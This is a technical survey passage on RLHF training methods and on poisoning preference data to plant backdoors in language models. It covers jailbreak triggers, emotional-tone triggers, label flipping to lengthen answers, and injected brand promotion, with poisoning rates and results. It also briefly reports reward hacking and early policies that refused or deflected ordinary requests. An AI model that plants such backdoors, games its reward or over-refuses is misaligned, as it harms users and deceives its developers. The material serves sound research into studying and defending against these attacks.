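1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch. Ziegler and colleagues used batches of 512 or 1,024.
2. The reward model scores each finished response. The developer's code subtracts the KL penalty, which Ouyang and colleagues spread over the individual tokens.
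3. A separate *value network* predicts how much reward the response will earn, given the prompt and the text so far. The difference between the reward that followed and this prediction is the *advantage*. A positive advantage means that the response turned out better than expected.
4. A gradient step makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.
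5. After a few passes over the batch, the developer discards it, and the updated policy writes new responses.

The word "proximal" refers to the limit on the size of the update in step 4. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it, and let a be the advantage. PPO maximises the smaller of ρ · a and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · a, where clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With the common setting ε = 0.2, once the probability of a token with positive advantage has risen by 20%, raising it further does not increase the objective. Clipping restricts the change in each round, while the KL penalty restricts how far the policy moves from the reference policy over the whole run.

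Stiennon and colleagues gave the value network its own parameters because, if it shared them with the policy, updates to the value predictions could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. They initialized the value network from the reward model, which already predicts something close to what the value network must learn.

PPO can reinforce only the responses that the policy samples during training. Ziegler and colleagues' policies sampled 2 million responses in an entire run. A response with a one-in-a-million chance each time would appear about twice, so PPO would have almost no opportunity to reinforce it. But at the optimum, an 80/20 preference with β = 0.1 multiplies a response's odds by about a million, which would make a one-in-a-million response roughly as common as its alternative. The formula for π* gives the result of unlimited training, and a real run can stop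 far short of that for rare text.

Rare behaviour can still become common if it shares features with text that the policy already writes, as in the earlier example of invented links. But a high score for text unlike anything the policy produces will have little effect until the policy begins to sample something similar.

### From summaries to assistants

By 2020 the components of the method existed, and later papers mainly changed the data and the scale. Ziegler and colleagues had updated the reward model continually while annotators worked, which made poor labelling hard to catch in time. Stiennon and colleagues switched to large batches of comparisons and trained their annotators closely, and the annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model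 about ten times larger trained only to imitate examples.

InstructGPT extended the method from one task to almost any prompt a customer might submit. Ouyang and colleagues report that annotators preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. PPO made the models worse at some standard language tests, so the team mixed in updates that raise the probability of pretraining text. This largely restored the scores without making annotators like the responses less.

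In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic added harmlessness as a second goal, collecting one dataset for helpfulness and another in which annotators tried to provoke harmful responses. They also retrained the reward model and the policy about once a week, then had annotators talk to the new policy. In a controlled test with datasets of equal size, people clearly preferred a model trained partly on data from these later rounds. In this cycle, each week's labels influence the reward and also help determine which responses annotators see the following week.

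In collecting the harmlessness data, annotators picked the *more* harmful of two responses to explore how badly the model might behave. The conversations therefore became more harmful, and the dataset contained few examples of a sophisticated answer to a harmful request. A flat refusal was easy to learn and scored very well. Early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. No label was false, but the reward model had been trained on too few good alternatives to refusal, and training pushed the policy toward the responses that the reward model scored highest.

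Continued optimisation against any learned reward eventually makes the responses worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies with a range of KL penalties and had people judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, the quality predicted by the reward model kept rising while people's ratings fell, until the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

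Bai and colleagues looked for the same failure without collecting new judgements. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. Both models gave the policy similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. Both models could make the same mistake, so this test gives a lower bound on the problem. It would also miss poisoned pairs spread evenly over both halves.

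The KL penalty used by Bai and colleagues did little to restrain the policy. They set β to 0.001, and the divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward. A reward difference of 0.1 corresponds to a preference of 52.5% to 47.5%. They remark that the penalty might be entirely unnecessary. Taken literally, the odds relation would raise the 4-to-1 odds of an 80/20 preference to the thousandth power, so the amount of training must have limited the policy in practice. They found that the reward grew roughly with the square root of the divergence, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence.

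### Best-of-N training

Best-of-N training needs no reinforcement learning algorithm, because the policy only imitates the highest-scoring of its own N responses. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) applies this method to rewritten answers, but its scoring function measures how well each rewrite incorporates a person's written comments and is not learned from preference pairs. Bai and colleagues used only the selection step, usually with N = 16, to show their annotators better responses.

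Suppose the policy adds an invented link to 1% of its answers, and the reward model always scores an answer with a link above one without. The highest-scoring of 16 answers then has a link whenever at least one of the 16 does, which happens 1 − 0.99^16 = 14.9% of the time. If fine-tuning on the selected answers reproduces that share exactly, a second round raises it to about 92%. If the policy had started at 0.01%, the first round would raise the share to only 0.16%, and if it had started at zero, the share would stay there.

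Best-of-N training, like PPO, depends on what the policy already writes. It uses less of the information in the scores because it keeps only the best of the 16 answers, while PPO would also learn from the bad ones. One round of fine-tuning on the winner can't move the policy very far, because the divergence of the best of N samples from the original policy is roughly log N, or 2.8 for N = 16. Bai and colleagues noticed that their reinforcement learning curves resembled those from best-of-N selection, and raised the possibility that much of RLHF concentrates the model on behaviour it already had.

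### DPO: fitting the policy to the pairs directly

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a poor reward model can badly harm the policy trained on it. PPO also requires running several large networks at once. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling from the policy during training.

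They start from the expression for the reward found earlier:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry likelihood needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain β log Z(x), so the sum that nobody can compute cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( β log [π*(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)] − β log [π*(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)] ).

The right-hand side contains only the two policies and β. A developer can therefore put the policy being trained in place of π* and adjust it to make the observed labels as probable as possible. This gives the DPO loss for one preference pair:

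loss = −log σ( β log [π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)] − β log [π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)] ).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the reward model's loss with β log(π/π_ref) as the score. At the start of training, the policy π equals the reference policy π_ref, so every margin is zero and every pair has the same weight in the gradient. After that, pairs that the score still ranks wrongly get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weighting, and the model's output degenerated.

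In the example with shares of 70/30 and labels of 80/20, the DPO loss is lowest when β times the change in log-odds equals log 4. With β = 0.5, the log-odds must rise by 2.77, which multiplies the odds by 16 and again gives a share of 97.4%. DPO and reinforcement learning thus have the same target when the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly. In tests on sentiment, summarisation and short dialogues, with models of at most 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better.

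PPO and DPO train toward the same target using different data. PPO learns from text that the policy has just written, while DPO learns from the responses in the dataset, whoever wrote them, even if the policy would almost never have produced them. Under DPO, an injected response therefore changes the policy's probabilities directly rather than through a reward model.

To lower the loss, training only has to widen the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. It can do this by making the rejected response much less probable, even if the chosen one also becomes slightly less probable. This is one way a policy can learn to rank an attacker's text first but rarely write it.

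DPO also needs a reference policy, ideally the model that wrote the responses in the dataset. If a developer downloaded the dataset but doesn't have that model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The developer then uses those responses twice, first for fine-tuning and then in the preference comparisons for DPO.

### Unanimous preferences and the KL penalty

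DPO has no explicit KL penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint enters the loss only through the reference policy. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this constraint can fail when the labels are unanimous or nearly so.

The problem follows from the odds relation. With labels of 80/20, raising β from 0.5 to 2 reduces A's share from 97.4% to 82.4%. If every label favours A, the preference odds are infinite and stay infinite when raised to any positive power, so the optimal policy never produces B, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty for never producing B is only β × log(1/0.7), or 0.36β, while the fitted reward margin can grow without limit.

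Most pairs get only one label, so a preference that 80% of people share usually enters the data as 100 to 0. Azar and colleagues argue that classic RLHF suffers less from this than DPO because its separate reward model tends to underfit the labels, which unintentionally keeps the reward margins finite.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses a different loss, a squared error that pushes the gap in log-odds towards a fixed target of 1/(2β). With β = 0.5 the target is 1, so even unanimous labels multiply the odds by only about 2.7. In the example, A's share would rise from 70% to 86%.

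The objection applies to the exact minimum of the DPO loss. A short run at a low learning rate stops well before that minimum, and responses that share features constrain one another's probabilities. How far the policy drifts from the reference model therefore depends on the training schedule as well as on β, so β limits drift less reliably than the formula suggests.

### Learned rewards beside automatic checks

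Developers no longer need a learned reward for some tasks, because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against tests. DeepSeek-AI (2025) used such checks to train its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. It avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it found them vulnerable to *reward hacking*, in which the policy scores well without doing the task properly. A later stage of training still used reward models to judge helpfulness and harmlessness on general prompts.

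The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a similar division. Rules score the outputs they can check, a language model grades answers that have a reference solution, and a reward model trained on human preference data scores the rest. Conversational systems such as the *CharacterFlywheel* chatbot also still use learned scores. In pipelines like these, a corrupted preference label can't make a wrong sum count as correct, but it can still affect the model's tone and, where the reward covers harmlessness, which requests it refuses.

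## Backdoors planted through preference labels, from 2023

A false preference label competes with honest labels on similar pairs. An attacker gains a lot by using a trigger to separate the false labels from the honest ones.

### Ten labels, with and without a trigger

In the earlier example, the reference policy writes response A 70% of the time and B 30%, and annotators prefer A in 80 of 100 comparisons. With β = 0.5, the trained policy writes A 97.4% of the time. An attacker then contributes ten more labels. An honest annotator would have picked A in all ten, but the attacker marks B as chosen in nine of them.

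Adding these labels to the honest ones gives A 81 wins and B 29. The preference odds drop from 4 to 2.79, and the policy odds become 2.33 × 2.79² = 18.2 to 1. A's share falls to 94.8%, so an attacker who supplies 9% of the labels moves the policy by less than three percentage points. Cutting A's share to one half would take about 137 poisoned labels in the same nine-to-one proportion, which is more than the honest annotators supplied.

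If the attacker's ten prompts instead contain a trigger that appears in nobody else's prompts, the only evidence for triggered prompts is one win for A and nine for B. The preference odds are 1 to 9, the policy odds are 2.33 × (1/9)² = 0.029 to 1, and A's share is 2.8%.

| Labels that determine the scores | Wins for A | Wins for B | A's share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest labels only | 80 | 20 | 97.4% |
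| Honest and false labels pooled | 81 | 29 | 94.8% |
| False labels only, for prompts with the trigger | 1 | 9 | 2.8% |

The trigger works because no other labels compete with the attacker's on triggered prompts. The attacker controls 100% of the labels on those prompts, though only 9% of the whole dataset. On prompts without the trigger, A's share stays at 97.4%.

### What the reward network has to learn

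The calculation gives triggered prompts their own scores, but a reward network starts training without that separation. It scores both kinds of prompt with the same parameters, and a triggered prompt may differ from an ordinary one by a single word. Until the network learns to distinguish them, A scores log 4 higher than B in both cases, and each reversed label contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.8 toward reducing that gap.

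Shrinking A's lead everywhere would reduce the loss on the reversed labels but raise it on the honest pairs. Shrinking it only when the trigger is present would reduce the loss on the reversed labels without affecting the honest pairs. With enough examples, we expect training to find this second solution. Raising or lowering the scores of all responses to a triggered prompt by the same amount would not help, because anything that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the margin. The network has to learn that the trigger changes which *responses* are good.

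The reward model may learn this only partly. Suppose its margin for triggered prompts is −0.405, halfway between log 4 (1.386) and −log 9 (−2.197). It then ranks B above A and predicts that people would choose B 60% of the time. But the fully trained policy still writes A in 50.9% of its responses, because it started out favouring A. A reward model can therefore rank the attacker's response higher without making it the more common one.

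### BadGPT: a backdoor in a sentiment task

*BadGPT* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes its attack as the first backdoor attack on the reinforcement learning stage of a language model. The experiments used IMDB, a dataset of 50,000 film reviews, in place of human preferences. The reward model was DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and the policy was GPT-2. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack success rate was 97.23% for the reward model and 98.37% for the policy trained against it. The policy's accuracy on clean inputs was 92.64%, compared with 93.76% without the attack.

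The attacker here is much more powerful than a dishonest annotator, because the victim downloads the reward model and the training algorithm from the attacker, who has controlled the whole training process. The task is also very easy to corrupt. In the printed examples, the policy labels a review "positive" or "negative", so giving the attacker's answer only requires choosing the other of two words it already uses. Shi and colleagues describe these as initial experiments, and the paper gives little detail on how they trained the policy. It shows that a backdoor can pass from a reward model to a policy under favourable conditions.

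### A jailbreak backdoor in the reward model

Rando and Tramèr attempted a harder attack, a universal jailbreak backdoor. This is a trigger meant to make the model comply with any harmful request, including requests on subjects absent from the poisoned data. The attacker is one annotator in a pipeline like Anthropic's, who writes harmful prompts containing the trigger and marks the more harmful response as the better one.

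They simulated this annotator instead of hiring people. The harmlessness part of Anthropic's public dataset holds roughly 42,500 pairs. In a random subset of these, they added the trigger to the prompt and swapped the labels. They then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on the chosen responses, and trained reward models from the fine-tuned models. They measured how often each reward model scored the safer response higher on about 2,200 test pairs, with and without the trigger.

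| Poisoning rate (harmlessness pairs) | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

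A clean 7B model ranks 73.3% of the triggered pairs correctly, so a model with exactly reversed rankings would get 26.7%. Poisoning just 212 pairs, or 0.5% of the data, moves accuracy two thirds of the way from the first figure to the second. At 5% the reversal is nearly complete, and further poisoning adds little. Accuracy without the trigger hardly changes at any poisoning rate. This fits the ten-label example, since all the labels on triggered prompts are false.

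The larger model was no harder to poison. Six other triggers, one of them a single token, gave similar results. Poisoning the pairs with the clearest difference in harmfulness worked about as well as poisoning pairs chosen at random.

The reward model also reversed its preferences more confidently as the poisoning rate rose. Rando and Tramèr compared each pair's reward margin with and without the trigger. For a clean model, the two margins rise and fall together. For a heavily poisoned model, the pairs with the largest margins for the safe response without the trigger tend to have the largest margins for the harmful response with it.

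### From the reward model to the policy

They then trained 7B and 13B policies with PPO against the poisoned 7B reward models. For 224 test prompts, they generated responses with and without the trigger, taking the most probable token at each step. A clean reward model scored the responses for harmlessness. They removed the trigger before scoring so that only the responses could affect the scores.

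The backdoor appeared in the policy only once 5% of the harmlessness pairs, about 2,100, were poisoned, and it was stronger at 10%. Policies of both sizes behaved alike. When poisoning rose from 4% to 5%, the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts fell only from 30.4% to 28.2%, but the policy went from showing no clear backdoor to having one.

A second pass of PPO over the prompts lowered the poisoning threshold to 3%, though the backdoor was weaker than at 5% with a single pass. Restricting the attack to one harmful topic also lowered the threshold to 3%, but the attack worked poorly on other topics. Training for helpfulness as well as harmlessness made no difference.

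Supervised fine-tuning alone, on the same data with 5% or 10% of it poisoned, did not produce a universal backdoor. The behaviour did not carry over to unseen prompts and topics. An earlier attack on supervised fine-tuning needed only about 100 poisoned examples, according to Rando and Tramèr, but it had a narrower aim, such as producing negative statements about one chosen subject. They attribute PPO's broader effect to its ability to generalise, but did not test how that happens. One plausible reason is that PPO rewards whatever harmful answer the policy writes, while fine-tuning raises the probability of particular texts. The result does not show that fine-tuning data are safe from poisoning in general, because the experiment used old preference responses, not demonstrations designed for an attack.

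### Why a poisoned reward need not yield a poisoned policy

According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), altering preference labels affects the learned policy less directly and less predictably than altering numerical rewards. One reason is that the reward only multiplies the odds the reference policy already gives a response. In the triggered version of the ten-label example, B's odds grow by a factor of 81, which makes B dominant if it started with a probability of 30%, but not 0.1%.

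B's starting share also affects how quickly the policy learns. Let q be B's share and m the reward margin in its favour. With only two responses, the gradient of expected reward with respect to B's log-odds is m × q(1 − q). The KL penalty adds nothing to the gradient at the start, because the policy still equals the reference policy.

| B's share before training | B's share at the optimum | Initial pull towards B, per unit of margin |
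|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97.2% | 0.21 |
| 10% | 90.0% | 0.09 |
| 1% | 45.0% | 0.0099 |
| 0.1% | 7.5% | 0.0010 |

A response that starts at 0.1% gets about 210 times less pull than one that starts at 30%, and PPO will rarely sample it.

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result. For any prompt, the size of the gradient is at most a constant times the 2/3 power of the reward's standard deviation over the policy's own responses. The constant depends on the response length and the network. If the policy almost always refuses a request, its responses all earn about the same reward and the gradient nearly vanishes, however highly the reward model would score a harmful answer. The same holds for PPO at the start of each round.

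They expect this problem when training is meant to reverse something the model already does, as it is with a jailbreak backdoor. Their experiments involved no poisoning. They trained GPT-2 and T5, another small model, on seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, responses to many prompts had low rewards that barely varied, and reinforcement learning hardly improved those responses.

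Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this weakness, because it raises the probability of the demonstrated text whether or not the policy would have sampled it. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after a little fine-tuning on 1% of the inputs reached 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them. Harmful demonstrations could similarly lead the policy to sample harmful text, which a poisoned reward would then reinforce. Rando and Tramèr left the poisoned pairs in their fine-tuning data, but they say the attack also works when that data is clean.

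Ranking accuracy also doesn't fully measure how strongly a reward model will move a policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models. One ranked every pair correctly but gave the policy's responses very similar scores, and the policy improved more slowly under it than under models that ranked only about 65% of the policy's own pairs correctly. Across these runs, the initial spread of rewards correlated at 0.98 with the rise in training reward after one epoch.

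An accuracy of 28.2% on triggered prompts therefore shows which response a poisoned reward model tends to score higher, but not by how much. The growing margins that Rando and Tramèr observed may explain part of the jump between 4% and 5%, where accuracy barely changed.

Razin, Wang and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy can depend on where the responses came from. One of their reward models correctly ranked 76.2% of the pairs in a public dataset but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy. Rando and Tramèr's test pairs came from Anthropic's models rather than from LLaMA-2, so the scores might be almost perfectly reversed on those pairs but less so on the LLaMA-2 policy's own responses.

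The policy also has to encounter the trigger during PPO. Rando and Tramèr reused the preference prompts for PPO, so poisoning 5% of the pairs also put the trigger into 5% of the PPO prompts. A higher poisoning rate therefore makes the reward model more confident and gives the policy more triggered prompts to train on. Their runs do not fully separate these two effects, but two passes at 3% contain more triggered prompts than one pass at 5% and still gave a weaker backdoor, so they conclude that the rate matters more than the number of triggered prompts.

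One pass of PPO is also short and can stop far from the optimum. A second pass brought out the backdoor at 3% poisoning, which suggests that the reward model was already sufficiently poisoned and the policy had not finished learning from it. The test may also make the threshold look sharper than it is. It takes the most probable token at each step, which hides behaviour that has become common but not yet dominant, so a policy whose share of harmful answers rose from 1% to 40% could look almost unchanged.

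### How far the 5% figure carries

Rando and Tramèr list several limits of their attack. It assumes that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts in PPO and does not check for adversarial labels. If the developer took the PPO prompts from another source, a rare trigger would probably never appear in them, and the attack through the reward model would be unlikely to work. Good quality checks should also raise the number of pairs an attacker needs.

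Another limitation is that all the responses came from an existing dataset, which could make the figure too high. The simulated annotator never saw what the attacked model would write, so it could not adapt the prompts to it. In a live pipeline, the annotator would falsely label the model's own responses, which should make the reversal of the reward model more relevant to PPO.

They also describe their RLHF pipeline as brittle, and some of the trained models wrote poorly formatted or useless text. The evidence that the attack is stealthy is an average harmlessness score that stayed steady on prompts without the trigger, but a useless reply can score well for harmlessness. In several of the printed examples, the models trained at 10% poisoning answered untriggered harmful requests with only an ellipsis, which an ordinary tester would notice immediately. The results are also average rewards,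 not attack success rates, and they come from a reward model that ranks only about 73% of pairs the way people do.

The obstacles described above, between the reward model and the policy, explain the robustness of RLHF better than its tolerance for noisy labels does. Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF is robust because it already tolerates such labels, since honest annotators often disagree, but this doesn't fit their own results very well. The reward model is the part that learns from noisy labels, and 212 false ones were enough to corrupt it. Ordinary disagreement also isn't tied to a trigger, so tolerating it gives little protection when all the labels on triggered prompts point the same way.

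Rando and Tramèr consider poisoning 5% of the comparisons likely impractical. That may be too optimistic, since Anthropic's busiest workers at one point each supplied an average of 4% of its comparisons. Two of them working together could have poisoned more than 5%, but they would have had to falsify most of their labels, and careful checks of individual workers might have caught that.

### RankPoison: flipped labels and longer answers

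In many annotation jobs, workers rank responses but do not write the prompts. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) criticise the two earlier attacks for ignoring this, and point out that a strange trigger word would be easy to spot in the data. Their attacker only flips labels on existing pairs. The attacker wants the model to give longer answers, which cost more when a service charges by the token, while remaining as safe as before.

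The RankPoison experiments used the original LLaMA-7B model, which was fine-tuned and then trained with RLHF on the harmlessness labels of a public dataset of 330,000 pairs, with 5% of the labels flipped. RankPoison selects which labels to flip, and it was compared with flipping the same number at random among pairs where the flip would favour the longer response. Without any trigger, RankPoison raised the average answer length from 63 to 86 tokens, and 73.1% of answers were longer than the clean model's answer to the same prompt, compared with 57.1% for random flips.

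In the backdoor version, the trigger was a common word at the start of a question. An attacker who cannot edit prompts has to use a trigger that honest users already write.

| Training data | Reward model prefers the longer response: trigger / no trigger | Average answer in tokens: trigger / no trigger | Answer longer than the clean model's: trigger / no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 32.9% / 43.6% | 65.3 / 62.3 | not applicable |
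| Random flips | 58.6% / 44.0% | 67.1 / 61.3 | 45.90% / 37.62% |
| RankPoison | 64.8% / 44.3% | 80.8 / 71.1 | 70.15% / 54.37% |

The random flips also poisoned the reward model without poisoning the policy. They nearly doubled how often the reward model preferred the longer response to a triggered question, but the policy's answers grew by less than two tokens.

RankPoison made the policy's answers to triggered questions longer, as intended, but it also made answers to untriggered questions about nine tokens longer. Its reward model treated untriggered questions almost exactly as the clean one did, so the reward model had learned to separate the two kinds of question better than the policy had. The same network writes both kinds of answer, and training it to write at length after one opening word can easily make it write at length in general. Some of the increase could also be ordinary variation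 between training runs. Training a second clean model would have shown how large that variation is and how far above chance the 54.37% lies.

The common trigger also explains why the effect is modest compared with the ten-label example. The word opened fewer than a quarter of the questions, so flipping 5% of the dataset's labels covered more than a fifth of the triggered pairs. The correct labels on the remaining pairs still counteracted the false ones. The advantage of a common trigger is that it occurs naturally in the PPO prompts, so the attacker doesn't need the developer to reuse anything.

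The model became somewhat less safe in the backdoor experiment. The share of harmful answers rose from 8.5% to 14.3% on questions without the trigger, but only from 1.9% to 2.6% on questions with it. The attack was therefore less stealthy than Wang and colleagues intended.

Like Rando and Tramèr, they found that the poisoning rate and the length of training were important in their other experiments, which used no trigger. The attack had no effect at 1%, and RankPoison needed at least 3%. More PPO epochs made the attack stronger. The reward model trained for a single epoch preferred longer responses most often, but the policy trained against it wrote the shortest answers of the three they compared. Another trigger-free attack, which targeted exclamation marks, had a far larger effect. Exclamation marks appeared with a frequency of 76.3% after poisoning, compared with 1.7% for the clean model.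 Adding punctuation is a small change that a policy can easily sample by chance, unlike a detailed answer to a request it usually refuses.

RankPoison assumes an attacker who can see the whole preference dataset, which Wang and colleagues call a worst case. An ordinary annotator sees only a small part of the data, so their label flips would be closer to the random ones, which barely changed the policy's answers in the backdoor experiment.

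### Triggers that are a tone, not a word

A backdoor triggered by a fixed word may not activate if the user phrases the request differently. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether preference data can tie harmful behaviour to an emotion instead. The trigger was an angry tone in a request with violent intent, expressed in many different ways. Another language model judged whether each response was harmful, and its judgements matched human ones for 98.5% of the 200 responses checked.

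Most of the experiments used DPO. For an 8-billion-parameter model with a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack succeeded on 86.1% of test prompts with angry wording from the training data and on 85.6% with wording the model had never seen. When the training data contained only one angry phrase, the attack succeeded on 53.3% of prompts with new wording. It also worked for anger about unfamiliar topics, and separate experiments with fear gave similar results. The models had evidently learned something about the tone itself. This makes the trigger harder to find by searching for repeated words, and an upset user could set off the backdoor without knowing it exists.

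Dutta and colleagues also ran PPO on two models with 2 and 3 billion parameters. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack succeeded on 57.3% and 65.5% of prompts with unseen angry wording. A rare-word trigger of the kind Rando and Tramèr used succeeded on about 62% of prompts for both models. This seems to contradict the finding that PPO needs a poisoning rate of about 5%.

But much of that success did not depend on the trigger. The models trained with the rare word also gave harmful answers to 42.0% and 43.7% of violent requests written in an angry tone without the word. At 1%, the word seems to have added only about 20 percentage points. Between 22% and 24% of the control prompts also drew harmful answers, although only a quarter of them were violent requests. Most of the rest were ordinary helpfulness prompts, so these models probably complied with many violent requests whether or not a trigger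 was present. The PPO comparison includes no unpoisoned model, so it cannot show how much of this the poisoning caused.

The two studies also measured different things. Dutta and colleagues counted harmful answers to violent requests, while Rando and Tramèr looked for a change in average reward across all kinds of harmful prompts. A model with weaker safety training that already complies fairly often gives PPO plenty of harmful answers to reinforce, so a lower poisoning rate may be enough. The 5% figure is therefore best read as the threshold for one pipeline and one measure.

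## Poisoned responses and user ratings, 2024–2025

False labels alone do little to promote a response that the policy almost never writes. An attacker who also supplies the response avoids much of this problem. If the developer fine-tunes on the chosen responses, the policy learns to write the attacker's text before reinforcement learning begins.

In the earlier example with nine-to-one labels, a response that started with a probability of 0.1% reached only 7.5% at the optimum. If imitation first raises that probability to 2%, the same labels bring it to 62%. Imitation also makes the response common enough for a short training run to sample.

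### Best-of-Venom: advertising without a trigger

Baumgärtner and colleagues tested whether this combination could make a model mention a chosen company or group in a positive or negative tone. The six targets were Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell. They tested each target in both tones on two datasets, for a total of 24 attacks.

Google's language model PaLM 2 wrote the poisoned responses by editing preferred responses from the dataset to mention the target, so they stayed close to the originals in wording and meaning. In one printed example, advice about wrinkles ends with a line praising Coca-Cola. The attacker then added three kinds of pairs to each dataset.

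| Chosen response | Rejected response | Pairs added to SHP | Pairs added to HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention in the wanted tone | Originally rejected response | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Mention in the wanted tone | Mention in the opposite tone | 750 | 500 |
| Originally rejected response | Mention in the opposite tone | 750 | 500 |

SHP is the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, and HH-RLHF here means the basic helpfulness part of Anthropic's public dataset. The injected pairs made up 1% of the preference pairs in SHP and 4.6% of those in HH-RLHF. The chosen responses from the first row were the only injected text that also entered the fine-tuning data. They made up 5.1% of the SHP demonstrations, a much smaller set than the SHP preference pairs, and 2.3% of the HH-RLHF demonstrations.

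### What the reward model learned

The reward model was a 3-billion-parameter version of FLAN-T5, an openly available Google model. Baumgärtner and colleagues measured how often it scored the attacker's text above the response that people had preferred. They repeated the test with a similar name in place of the target, such as Pepsi for Coca-Cola.

| Dataset and tone | Clean reward model prefers the mention | Poisoned reward model prefers the mention | Poisoned reward model, similar name |
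|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, positive | 30.5% | 95.2% | 76.2% |
| HH-RLHF, negative | 13.9% | 80.4% | 51.3% |
| SHP, positive | 62.1% | 91.2% | 74.9% |
| SHP, negative | 67.4% | 88.5% | 75.9% |

On ordinary test pairs, poisoning left the reward model's accuracy at about 72% for HH-RLHF and 73% for SHP.

The training pairs labelled both the attacker's text and the originally preferred responses as better than rejected ones, but never compared the two with each other. A likely explanation is that a favourable mention of the target was a much more reliable clue than ordinary quality. Good responses are preferred for many reasons, and the reward model predicts only about 72% of the labels on ordinary pairs. In the attacker's pairs, the response with the favourable mention is always preferred, and a name is easy for a network to detect. As with other unanimous labels, the loss keeps falling as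 the score for that feature grows.

The drop for similar names suggests that the reward model learned both the name and something about the surrounding text. An attacker promoting Coca-Cola would therefore also promote Pepsi slightly.

Length explains part of the result on HH-RLHF, where responses are short and a mention makes them longer. Always choosing the longer response would favour the attacker's text in 78.5% of positive cases and 75.0% of negative ones. The 80.4% for negative mentions is therefore weak evidence on its own that the reward model had learned to detect the name. The swapped names are better evidence because they barely change the length.

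Without the opposite-tone pairs, the HH-RLHF reward model learned to reward the name regardless of tone. It preferred the attacker's text 99.6% of the time, but it also preferred a mention in the wrong tone to the original response more than 99% of the time. With these pairs, it preferred the original response to a wrong-tone mention 78.7% of the time, about as often as a clean reward model did. However, it also preferred the attacker's text less often, 87.8% of the time on average.

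### Why each round amplifies the mention

The policy was an 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5. After fine-tuning, it went through three rounds of best-of-N training with N = 32.

If the reward model selected winners at random, fine-tuning on them would leave the mention's share of responses unchanged. If it always ranked responses with the mention first, a mention in 2% of responses would appear in 48% of the winners, because at least one of the 32 samples contains it on 48% of prompts. Fine-tuning on those winners would raise the mention's share for the next round, as in the earlier example of invented links.

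A real reward model falls between these two cases. The results below show how often the top-ranked response mentioned the target in the intended tone, averaged over the six targets.

| Dataset and tone | After fine-tuning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, positive | 9.6% | 56.7% | 95.2% | 99.8% |
| HH-RLHF, negative | 1.3% | 4.5% | 15.8% | 32.8% |
| SHP, positive | 19.3% | 63.9% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
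| SHP, negative | 6.3% | 11.2% | 11.9% | 13.5% |

The averages hide large differences between targets. Negative mentions of Antifa on HH-RLHF rose from 1.9% to 8.5%, 26.6% and 55.7%, so the odds grew roughly four- or fivefold in each of the first two rounds and 3.5-fold in the third. Negative mentions of Shell on SHP rose from 5.3% to 6.6%, then fell to 3.0%. Selection amplifies a pattern only when responses containing it are selected more often than their share of the samples, and makes it rarer when they are selected less often.

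The reward model's accuracy on test pairs doesn't reliably predict how much poisoning will change the policy. Positive mentions of refugees on HH-RLHF rose from 3.1% to 99.7%, while positive mentions of Coca-Cola on SHP rose from 3.2% to only 6.1%, although both reward models scored the attacker's text higher in about 95% of test pairs. Each test pair compared a response edited by PaLM 2 with a single original. During training, a response with a mention in FLAN-T5's own words has to score higher than 31 other responses from the same policy, which is a different and often harder test.

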